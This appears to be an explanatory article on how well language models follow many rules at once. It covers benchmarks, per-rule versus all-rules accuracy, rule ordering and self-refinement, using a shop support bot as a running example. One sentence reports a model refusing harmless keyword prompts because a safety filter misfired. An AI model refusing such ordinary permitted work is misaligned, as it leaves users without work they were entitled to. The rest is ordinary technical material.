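# Getting language models to follow many rules at once, and self-refinement as a remedy

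## Rules, conditions and the draft-critique-revise loop

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers who build products on one usually steer it by writing rules into the prompt, such as how long a reply may be, what it has to mention and what it must never promise. Researchers call the ability to respect such rules instruction following. Models often follow each of several rules when given it alone but break at least one when given them all together, and rules that apply only under some condition are particularly difficult. The simplest approach is single-pass prompting, in which the developer puts every rule into one prompt and uses the first answer. In self-refinement, which uses more computation, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the rules and rewrites it, with no further training.

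### A support assistant with eight rules

Suppose an online shop puts a language model behind its support chat and gives it these rules:

1. Use at most 60 words.
2. Greet the customer by name only in the first reply.
3. If the customer mentions a refund, ask for the order number first.
4. If the order is over 30 days old, offer store credit instead.
5. Never promise a delivery date.
6. Ask one question at most.
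7. Use the customer's language.
8. If the customer is upset, acknowledge the complaint.

A customer named Dana is furious that her kettle arrived broken, and she wants her money back. The reply "Hello Dana, I'm sorry the kettle arrived broken. What is your order number?" follows every rule that applies. Also asking when she bought the kettle would break the one-question rule, even though it looks more helpful because the 30-day rule depends on the date.

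Real support desks use rules like these. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, used language models to turn human customer-service conversations into written if-then procedures for 55 kinds of request, with conditions up to four levels deep. In their returns example, the agent first finds out the customer's membership level, then tells silver members that they can return only purchases from the last six months. Breaking the ban on delivery dates would resemble "overcommitting", which Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, count among four critical business risks, alongside faults such as admitting liability on the company's behalf. GPT-5.2, a leading model when they tested it, committed such faults in 40.6 percent of the relevant cases.

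Eight rules is a fairly short list compared with those given to real AI agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks, often with software tools). In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions for 50 such agents and found an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction.

### What a program can check and what needs judgement

A constraint, or rule, is a requirement on the output that someone can judge as followed or broken. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, adds a third verdict, "not applicable", and includes only rules specific enough to receive one of the three. "Be professional" is too broad to qualify unless someone splits it into more specific rules.

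The terminology is inconsistent. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues note in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) that some papers write "constraint" and others "instruction" for the same thing. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, instead uses "instruction" for a task description $x$ together with a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. A model follows the instruction only if its output satisfies every constraint in $C$, so satisfying seven out of eight counts as a failure.

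For some rules, a program called a checker can decide whether a reply complies, for example by counting words. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the IFEval benchmark entirely from such rules. They listed 25 types, including word counts, required and forbidden words, numbers of bullet points, the language of the response and a ban on commas. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", where the standard is unclear.

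Even a checker can misjudge a reply. One of Zhou and colleagues' rules requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has followed the rule, but a simple text match fails because of the asterisks used for formatting. They therefore also report a loose score, for which their program tries every combination of three edits (removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line) and accepts the reply if any version passes. This corrects the error with bold text, but it also accepts a reply that exceeds a word limit if deleting the first line brings it under. Loose scoring raised the share of GPT-4's answers counted as keeping every rule from 76.9 to 79.3 percent, with no change to the answers themselves.

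A word counter can't check tone or relevance, so evaluators use people or an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, compared automatic verdicts with human ones. On matters that a program can settle, such as length and keywords, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.0 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 95.4 percent when GPT-4 only picked out the relevant passage and a program gave the verdict. On open-ended questions, which a program can't settle, GPT-4 agreed with people 86.3 percent of the time. It is therefore better to let code decide whatever it can, and having a model find the relevant text first lets code decide more cases. For example, to check that an abstract has at least 100 words, Qi and colleagues have a model find the abstract and a program count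 the words.

Few of the shop's rules divide cleanly into those a program can check and those that need judgement. A program can check the 60-word limit. Counting question marks mostly settles the one-question rule, but it misses questions written without one, such as "Please tell me your order number". A program can search for dates, but it would miss "you'll have it before the weekend". Whether Dana is upset and whether the reply has acknowledged her complaint are matters of judgement.

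### Conditions and combinations

A conditional rule applies only when a stated condition holds. The shop's rules on refunds, old orders and upset customers all take this form. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) divides the model's work on such a rule into testing whether the condition holds and then producing the output that fits the result. Either step can fail. The model may not recognise "I want my money back" as a mention of a refund, or it may recognise the request but start processing it without the order number.

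The condition can concern the input, as with Dana's message, or the model's own output. Qi and colleagues cite formatting rules that apply only if the reply uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. No one can tell whether such a condition holds until a draft exists, which is one argument for checking after writing.

Rules can also be combined. ComplexBench, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, has a label for a single constraint and describes four ways to combine constraints.

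| Combination | What the output must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | Keep several rules at once | Summarise the news in bullet points, within 100 words |
| Chain | Complete several tasks in order | Introduce the Mona Lisa: first its year, then its background, then its impact |
| Selection | Follow the branch that a condition picks | Describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, otherwise in Chinese |
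| Nested | Put one combination inside another | If a customer's comment is negative, find the reason, then act according to whether the product is to blame |

In the shop, the word limit, the ban on delivery dates, the question limit and the language rule form a plain And. The refund rules are more complicated. A mention of a refund selects a branch, which contains a chain because the assistant must get the order number before it can look up the order's age. The age then selects between a refund and store credit. This takes at least two replies. Such structures occur mostly in professional use. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a large chat service and found that the everyday ones were relatively simple, while the professional ones included more selection and nesting.

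How requirements are combined also affects scoring. If an answer takes the wrong branch, Wen and colleagues mark every requirement inside the correct branch as failed. They also fail every task that follows a failed step in a chain. This is harsh, but people seem to judge similarly. In comparisons of two answers, the method agreed with human raters 61.4 percent of the time with this dependency rule and 57.4 percent without it.

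### Per-rule and all-rules accuracy

Take $m$ answers and $n$ rules, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ keeps rule $j$ and 0 if it breaks it. Per-rule accuracy is the share of individual rules kept, averaged over answers:

$$\text{per-rule accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

All-rules accuracy is the share of answers that keep every rule at once:

$$\text{all-rules accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

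The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so breaking a single rule makes the whole answer fail. Harada and colleagues, following IFEval, call the two measures instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

Here are three answers from the shop's assistant, all to customers who have just mentioned a refund, scored on four of the rules:

| | At most 60 words | No delivery date | One question at most | Asks for order number | All four |
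|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant kept 10 of the 12 rules, a per-rule accuracy of 83 percent. Only one of the three answers has no faults, so all-rules accuracy is 33 percent. If both faults were in Answer 2, per-rule accuracy would still be 83 percent, but all-rules accuracy would double to 67 percent. With eight rules and a per-rule accuracy of 90 percent, all-rules accuracy can range from 20 percent, if every fault is in a different answer, to 90 percent, if each faulty answer breaks all eight rules.

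The gap also appears in real models. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8 percent of the constraints in the agent instructions that Qi and colleagues collected, but it followed only 26.9 percent of the instructions in full. Across the benchmarks that Kutomanov reviews in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), all-rules accuracy also tends to fall as the number of rules grows.

A lenient judge can hide many of a model's failures to follow every rule. With ten rules in the prompt, Harada and colleagues found that 21.3 percent of responses followed all of them when a program did the checking, but 65.7 percent did when GPT-4o was the judge.

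Conditional rules change how accuracy is calculated. Suppose the second customer had never mentioned a refund. The order-number rule would then not apply to Answer 2, and the usual practice, which both Qi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues follow, is to leave it out. The denominator changes from $mn$ to the total number of applicable rules, here 11, so per-rule accuracy is 10/11, or 91 percent. All-rules accuracy is 2/3. Counting the inapplicable rule as kept would instead give a per-rule accuracy of 11/12. The difference is trivial here, but in a prompt with many rarely triggered conditions it would inflate the score considerably.

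If rules are left out of the score when their conditions aren't met, some mistakes go uncounted. An assistant that demands an order number from someone who only wants to know the opening hours has misapplied the refund rule, but its score doesn't change because that rule wasn't in force. To catch this, the developer has to add a rule for the opposite case: if nobody has mentioned a refund, do not ask for an order number.

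A model that complies with a rule might also have behaved that way without it. Huang and colleagues ran tasks with rules withheld to see what models do by default, then used the results and their own labelling to identify rules that go against those defaults. All 12 models they tested did worse on these rules, scoring 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points below their overall per-rule accuracy. A high score on "use the customer's language" is therefore weak evidence that the shop's chatbot follows rules, because it would probably do that unprompted. The 60-word limit is likely to be a better test.

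### Draft, critique, revise

Self-refinement divides the work after the first draft between a critic and a refiner. The critic is the model or prompt that reports which rules a draft breaks and how, and the refiner is the model or prompt that rewrites the draft using that critique. Suppose the rules allow one question, but the assistant's draft asks Dana for both her order number and the date of purchase. The critic should report that the draft has one question too many and that the one about the date can be cut. The refiner then produces the shorter version, and the critic can check it again. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which gave the approach its name, uses a single model to write the draft and play both roles under different prompts.

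Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks, including dialogue, which they gave as an example of a task with "multifaceted objectives". A good reply has to do several things at once, and a first draft can easily do some and neglect others. Dialogue researchers had been making this point for years. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had people rate conversations on eighteen qualities, eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations, because one overall grade doesn't show where a system is weak.

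Madaan and colleagues had their critic score each reply out of three on ten such qualities. In one example, a user brings up table tennis, and the draft reply is that it sounds like fun and is a great way to socialise. It got full marks for relevance, consistency, safety and fluency, but only one point each for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific, for a total of 20 out of 30. The revision suggests beginner tutorials. A single overall grade would have shown that the draft was mediocre, but not what the refiner should add.

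These ten qualities differ from rules, though. A reply can be somewhat engaging, but it either promises delivery by Friday or doesn't. The qualities also apply to every reply, while the shop's critic must first check whether Dana has mentioned a refund.

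## How compliance falls as rules are added

A model that rarely breaks any particular rule can still break at least one in most of its answers, because each added rule is another one it could break. If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, and breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another, then the probability that an answer follows all of them is $p^n$. With ten rules and a 95 percent chance of following each, this is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about four answers in ten break at least one rule.

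| Success rate per rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |

By the same formula, to keep all $n$ rules with probability $P$, a model needs a success rate of $P^{1/n}$ on each. To keep all 80 rules in one answer out of ten, it needs a rate of $0.1^{1/80} \approx 0.97$ per rule. The shop's assistant has only eight rules, but if the owner wants 95 percent of replies to follow all of them, the assistant must keep each rule about 99.4 percent of the time.

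Rules usually differ in difficulty, so the power $p^n$ becomes a product, $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$, and one difficult rule can largely determine its value. All-rules accuracy cannot exceed the success rate of the hardest rule, whether or not the rules are independent.

The assumption that compliance with each rule is independent of compliance with the others needs testing. In the earlier example of eight rules and a per-rule accuracy of 90 percent, all-rules accuracy would be 43 percent under independence, but it could be anything from 20 to 90 percent without that assumption.

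### One to ten rules

IFEval can't isolate the effect of the number of rules, because its three-rule prompts set different tasks from its one-rule prompts. Harada and colleagues therefore built ManyIFEval, which holds the task fixed. They took 216 of IFEval's writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and made ten versions of each, with one to ten rules. They used 15 of IFEval's 25 types of rule, leaving out those that combine badly or that models rarely follow even on their own. Their software never combined conflicting rules, such as all capitals and all lower case, and a program checks every answer.

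Here are the results for six of their models, in percent. The last column is the per-rule accuracy at ten rules raised to the tenth power, which is roughly how often a model would follow all ten rules if its success on each were independent of the others.

| Model | All rules kept, 1 rule | All kept, 5 rules | All kept, 10 rules | Per-rule accuracy, 10 rules | Independence estimate, 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
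| o3-mini (high effort) | 100 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 72 | 48 | 93 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 71 | 38 | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 57 | 21 | 85 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 63 | 19 | 87 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 40 | 2 | 75 | 6 |

These models perform nearly the same with one rule, but with ten, they follow every rule between 2 and 78 percent of the time. Ordinary benchmarks don't show this difference either. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B score within about two points of one another on IFEval, yet DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o follow all ten rules roughly ten times as often as Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who needs a model to follow many rules therefore can't choose one by its score on short rule lists.

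DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In an example that Harada and colleagues reproduce, R1 goes through the rules one at a time and plans how to meet each. o3-mini did better with more reasoning, following all ten rules in 53 percent of answers at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 78 percent at its highest. So a developer can get some improvement within a single pass by raising the reasoning effort, before building a self-refinement loop.

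GPT-4o's compliance fell more steeply than a simple calculation predicts. It kept every rule in 57.4 percent of answers with five rules and in 21.3 percent with ten. If it had kept each rule independently and at the same rate in both cases, it would have kept all ten in $0.574^2 \approx 0.33$ of answers. Either the failures weren't independent, or the model kept each rule less often when the list was longer.

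The per-rule figures support the second explanation. GPT-4o's per-rule accuracy was 94 percent with one rule, 89 percent with five and 85 percent with ten. Since $0.89^5 \approx 0.56$ and $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$, independence fits both measurements well when these lower rates are used. The four-point drop between five and ten rules leaves about a third fewer flawless answers than if the rate had stayed at 89 percent.

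An average can also hide one rule that a model almost always breaks. In StyleMBPP, a companion test, Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules to short programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. Its average accuracy per rule with all six was still 80 percent. If the rules had been independent and equally hard, 26 percent of its answers would have followed all six, but only 1 percent did. Across the models, the code passed its functional tests about as often as it had without the added rules, so a developer who checked only whether the programs worked would not have noticed the broken rules.

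### Predicting the whole from the parts

In an earlier paper in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する*, the same team (原田, 山崎 and colleagues, 2025) suggested that a developer can estimate how often a model will follow all its rules by multiplying the success rates of the individual rules. Two rules at 50 percent and two at 90 percent should give about 20 percent together, well below the 50 percent for either of the harder rules alone.

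They tried this on GPT-4o with ten rules, which make 120 combinations of three. On the 60 combinations set aside for testing, the model followed all three rules 61.9 percent of the time. Multiplying the rates at which it followed each rule alone predicted 65.2 percent. They then used the other 60 combinations to measure how often it followed each rule alongside two others, and multiplying those rates predicted 60.9 percent.

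原田 and colleagues offered two reasons why rules that share a prompt would behave almost independently. First, they had removed rules that contradict one another. Second, only a few rules matter at any point in the writing. For example, a licence notice belongs at the top of a program, and a limit on the length of variable names matters only when the program names a variable.

Three rules are an easy test, though, and the two ways of multiplying gave very different results when Harada and colleagues later tested six models with up to ten rules. The product of the rates measured for each rule alone was off from the true all-rules accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points at five rules and 34 points at ten. The product of the rates measured with the other rules present was off by 4 points at five rules and 2 points at ten. The earlier finding therefore holds only if the developer measures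 each rule inside a prompt of the intended length.

That makes the shortcut less of a shortcut. Anyone who has run the long prompts can simply count the flawless answers, so the estimate is mainly useful for new combinations of the same rules. Harada and colleagues also tried a logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probability, with nothing but the number of rules as its input:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bn$$

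Here $P$ is all-rules accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each model's data. The formula doesn't depend on which rules the prompt contains, yet its predictions for unseen combinations were off by only 4 points at five rules and 2 points at ten. About 500 answers, from 50 tasks at each number of rules, were enough for a stable fit.

Extrapolating to longer rule lists is riskier. The regression missed the result at ten rules by 15 points when it was fitted on prompts with up to five. The error fell to 9 points with prompts of up to seven rules, and to 3 points with up to nine. A developer who plans to double a rule list should test near the final length.

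All this evidence concerns unconditional rules about form, since Harada and colleagues left out if-then rules and multi-step procedures. The product rule will probably predict compliance less accurately for the shop's refund procedure, where one mistake causes others. If the assistant fails to notice that Dana wants a refund, it will also fail to ask for the order number and never reach the 30-day rule.

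### From 500 keywords to 5,000

Real prompts can contain far more than ten rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 rules, in steps of ten, and ran each model five times at every length. In their benchmark, IFScale, the model writes a business report, and each rule requires it to include a particular word. A program searches for the exact word, so "accountable" doesn't count if the list has "accountability".

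The score is per-rule accuracy, the share of the required words that appear. The best model at 500 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9 percent of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found three shapes of decline, which these models illustrate:

| Shape of decline | Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: almost perfect up to a point, then a steeper and more erratic fall | o3 (high effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
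| Linear: a steady fall | GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Exponential: a steep early fall that levels off | Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

All three models did almost perfectly with ten words, so a short test would not have shown how each model's compliance falls as more are added. A threshold is particularly awkward for a developer who adds rules gradually, because the prompt works until compliance suddenly drops.

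A model can score high on this measure and still produce many incomplete reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98.4 percent of the words when given a list of 100. If its omissions were independent, only about 20 percent of its reports would have contained every word.

Accurate answers also took longer. At high effort, o3 took 26 seconds with ten words and 220 seconds with 250, which is far too slow for a support chat. The scores leave out some failures, because Jaroslawicz and colleagues made the model try again if it refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote a report that another model judged incoherent.

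Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reran the test on newer models and shows that these 2025 figures are now badly out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, first repeated the original test on three of the original models. Its results came within 3 percentage points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they would fail.

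GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words by 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize concludes that leading models now start to lose track of rules at around 2,000, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier.

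The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact limits are less certain. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about 250 to each of the older models. Opus 4.7 also refused many prompts, apparently because some combinations of words set off a safety filter, so Arize had to remove risky words and retry.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems for Arize's conclusion that developers can now write very long instruction files, because including a word is about the easiest rule to follow. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one rule at a time, it included required keywords 98 percent of the time but met a requirement on how often a particular letter should appear only 62 percent of the time.

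### Eighty mixed rules

Models did much worse in a test with more varied rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the list in four formats (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put it either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules, and a program checked every essay.

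This table gives all-rules accuracy across all formats and both positions:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

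The percentages at 80 rules amount to four flawless essays out of 800, three from Gemini 3.5 Flash and one from Qwen 27B, although Eliav describes the rate as zero for every model. No essay was flawless at 120 rules or more.

Compounding alone can't produce a fall this steep. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8 percent of its essays, which corresponds to about 99.4 percent compliance per rule. At that rate, 60 percent of its essays would have been flawless at 80 rules, but none were. Compliance per rule had already fallen to 98.6 percent at 20 rules and 96.5 percent at 40, even though the average rule was getting easier. The five fixed rules, which Eliav regards as the harder kind, made up half of the list at ten rules but an eighth at 40.

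Reformatting the list didn't stop compliance from falling in any of the models. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text, and Qwen 35B's per-rule accuracy at 160 rules was 4.8 points higher with plain text. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message changed per-rule accuracy by up to 8.7 points, but it helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Developers can easily test both positions, but they shouldn't expect the same one to work best for every model.

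Some models can include 500 required words in a report, while others almost never satisfy 80 rules at once. Scoring explains part of this difference. A model that follows each of 80 independent rules 94 percent of the time will follow all of them in only about one in 140 attempts, so the same outputs can have a high per-rule score and a very low all-rules score. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though, because a model that includes all 500 words in every report also has an all-rules accuracy of 100 percent.

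In IFScale, a required word can go anywhere, and the model can add a paragraph to fit it in. In Eliav's essays, an extra paragraph would break the paragraph rule and might break the word-count rule too. By 80 rules, almost none of these essays followed all five fixed rules, so missing keywords weren't the only problem.

The models also differ. Arize tested its newer models only on keywords, and two of Eliav's five are small open models that ran with reasoning switched off. No newer model appears in both tests, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the rules. Eliav's test is the closer comparison for the shop, because the shop's assistant also has to fit its replies into a limited space.

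### Instruction capacity

Kutomanov objects that none of these tests isolates the effect of the number of rules. The rules in ManyIFEval differ in difficulty and all apply to one text, so each new rule narrows the range of answers that would satisfy the others. IFScale's words have to fit into one coherent report. Compliance may fall partly because the task has become harder for anyone, and the scores don't separate that from the limits of the model.

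Kutomanov instead uses a task in which the rules can't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless string of short nouns and a list of replacements, such as "stone" for "lake", and has to copy the text with every replacement made. Each rule concerns a different word, and none of the replacement words occurs in the original text. A program computes the only correct answer. Every occurrence of a word that needs replacing counts as a separate trial, so a 20-word text provides ten trials if two such words appear five times each.

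Kutomanov ran 2,958 of these tasks on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, with up to 256 rules and 642,430 trials in all. The analysis models the log-odds of a correct replacement, $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $\pi$ is its probability. It estimates how much they fall as the text gets longer, the model moves further through it, a larger share of the words needs replacing, the list of rules grows, and the relevant rule sits further down the list. Instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level when the other kinds of load are at their minimum.

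Under the lightest load, GPT-4o mini starts with log-odds of 18.8. Getting 95 percent of replacements right, across tasks of varying difficulty, requires 5.0, so the log-odds can fall by 13.8 before the model misses that target. Each doubling of the list lowers them by 0.43, or about 2.2 in total by the 37th rule. The growing penalty for rules further down the list lowers them by about another 11. The model therefore reaches its limit at 37 or 38 rules, give or take about six.

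If every word in the text needs replacing, the capacity falls to 18 or 19 rules. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly in a text made up of eight different words, but nearly all of them in a longer text with 64 different words. The number of rules is therefore an incomplete measure of load, because it doesn't reflect how often the model has to apply them.

The higher figure assumes both a short text and very sparse replacements, but no single task with 37 rules can have both. If only one distinct word in 16 needs replacing, the text must contain at least 592 words, and the penalty for length starts at around 274. The higher figure is therefore useful for comparing models under identical assumptions, while the 18 or 19 rules at full density are closer to what a user could observe. Both figures allow one replacement in 20 to be wrong, so neither is the number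 of rules the model can follow without mistakes.

GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and Kutomanov has published no figures for others. The method gives a limit as a number of rules, with a margin of error, whereas other benchmarks report a score at whatever list lengths their designers chose.

### Measuring a prompt of one's own

The shop's owner can't predict from these benchmarks whether a model will follow the eight rules in the shop's prompt, but can test it by running the complete prompt on a few hundred realistic customer messages and counting the replies that follow every applicable rule. The test needs enough messages about refunds and old orders, and from angry customers, to trigger the conditional rules, which might rarely apply in a random sample.

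With $m$ replies and a measured all-rules accuracy of $P$, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{m}}$$

If 160 of 200 replies are flawless, the success rate is 80 percent, give or take 5.5 points. Even if all 200 were flawless, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. The owner may want a larger sample for the ban on delivery dates, where one broken promise could be expensive.

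The same replies also show how often the assistant follows each rule when all the rules are given together. Suppose it follows each of seven rules 99 percent of the time and the one-question rule 85 percent of the time. If the rules are independent, 79 percent of replies will follow all eight. Raising the one-question rule to 99 percent would increase that to 92 percent, while perfecting the other seven would increase it only to 85 percent. A single weak rule like this may need only clearer wording or a small program that counts question marks.

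Testing the weak rule alone also helps. If the assistant still asks two questions when that is its only rule, shortening the list won't help. If it fails only when the other seven are present, the owner has reason to rely less on the first pass. Eliav suggests doing this from about 40 rules, for example by splitting the list over several turns or adding a pass that checks the answer, but hasn't yet tested whether compliance recovers. The shop may need to act well before 40, because all-rules accuracy for the weakest of Eliav's models was already below 60 percent at ten rules.

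## Why rules in one prompt are missed or misapplied

Suppose the shop's assistant replies to Dana without asking for her order number. It may have overlooked that rule in a list of eight, lost track of it while working out what to say about the kettle, or used its one question to ask something else. It may also have failed to recognise that she wants a refund. The reply looks the same in every case, but each cause needs a different fix. Researchers have shown fairly clearly when such failures are more common, but the explanations are mostly conjecture because few experiments examine the models' internal workings.

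### Omission and the order of the rules

When a list of rules is very long, models usually fail by ignoring a rule entirely rather than misapplying it. In the keyword test IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted omitted words separately from words the model used in a related form, such as "strategic" for "strategy". On short lists, many models made the two mistakes about equally often. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it altered one. Altered words made up a larger share of the errors for reasoning models such as o3.

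Jaroslawicz and colleagues also divided the error rate in the last third of each list by the rate in the first third. With few rules, the ratio was close to 1, so a rule's position hardly mattered. The ratio peaked around 150 to 200 rules, where models missed late rules more often than early ones. Beyond 300, it mostly fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5, as models began to miss rules throughout the list. Position therefore seems to matter most when a model is starting to struggle with the number of rules.

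A model may favour later rules over earlier ones. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Li and colleagues with lists of 3 to 20 required words. GPT-4 favoured words near the start of the list, while Llama 3 8B favoured words near the end.

Difficulty complicates this further. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave six models prompts with seven rules each, and rearranged the same rules into twelve orders. They measured a rule's difficulty by how often models broke it, and then scored each order with an index:

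$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{N_{\text{con}} - N_{\text{dis}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs of rules in which the harder one comes first, $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number in which the easier one comes first, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. The index is 1 when the list runs from hardest to easiest and −1 when it runs from easiest to hardest. With three rules in the order hardest, easiest, middling, two pairs have the harder rule first and one doesn't, so the index is 1/3.

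Most of the models did better with the hard rules first. Llama 3 8B's per-rule accuracy rose from 53.3 percent with the easiest first to 61.0 percent with the hardest first. Three different orders with the same index differed by only 1.4 points, so the gain is probably not noise. It was very uneven, however:

| Type of rule, from hardest to easiest | Kept, easiest rules first | Kept, hardest rules first |
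|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Required ending or quotation marks | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Postscript or placeholders | 81.2% | 74.6% |

(The table leaves out three rule types of medium difficulty.) The language and comma rules scored far higher when they moved up the list, and the two easiest types scored a few points lower when they moved down. This may be only because the model followed early rules better and the hard rules had more room to improve. Zeng and colleagues' design doesn't separate that explanation from a benefit of the hard-to-easy order itself. An advantage for early rules would also be the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B, so the effect may depend on the kind of rule as well as the model.

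The pattern changed when the user stated the task first and then added the rules one message at a time. Llama 3 8B followed 87.2 percent of the postscript and placeholder rules when they came last, but only 16.6 percent when they came first. It also followed length rules more often when they came late. In a conversation, models may therefore follow the most recent rules more often than earlier ones.

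These results give the shop's owner a reason to try several orders of the same eight rules and see whether the model gets better at following the rule it follows least often. This takes little effort, though the results don't provide a reliable way to order the rules.

Similar items can also interfere with each other. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model reads a stream of updates to named values and has to report the latest value of each. With text length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two names and below 5 percent with 46. If rules interfere in the same way, a model given a 30-day limit for refunds, a 14-day limit for exchanges and a 60-day limit for repairs might apply the wrong limit. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and Sun tested recall of values, and a model can recall a rule perfectly and still break it.

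### Competition with the task

A model has to follow the rules while doing something else, such as answering a customer's question. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to prospective memory, psychologists' term for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People are more likely to forget such things when they are busy.

To look for a similar effect in models, Mittal took 90 of IFEval's prompts, each containing a writing task with a format rule, and appended a second task. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. A program checked the format rule. The table shows how often the models kept it:

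| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Every added task lowered compliance, by 1 to 20 percentage points. More work didn't always lower it further, since DeepSeek did better with three arithmetic problems than with one. The figures for five problems have margins of error of about 13 points.

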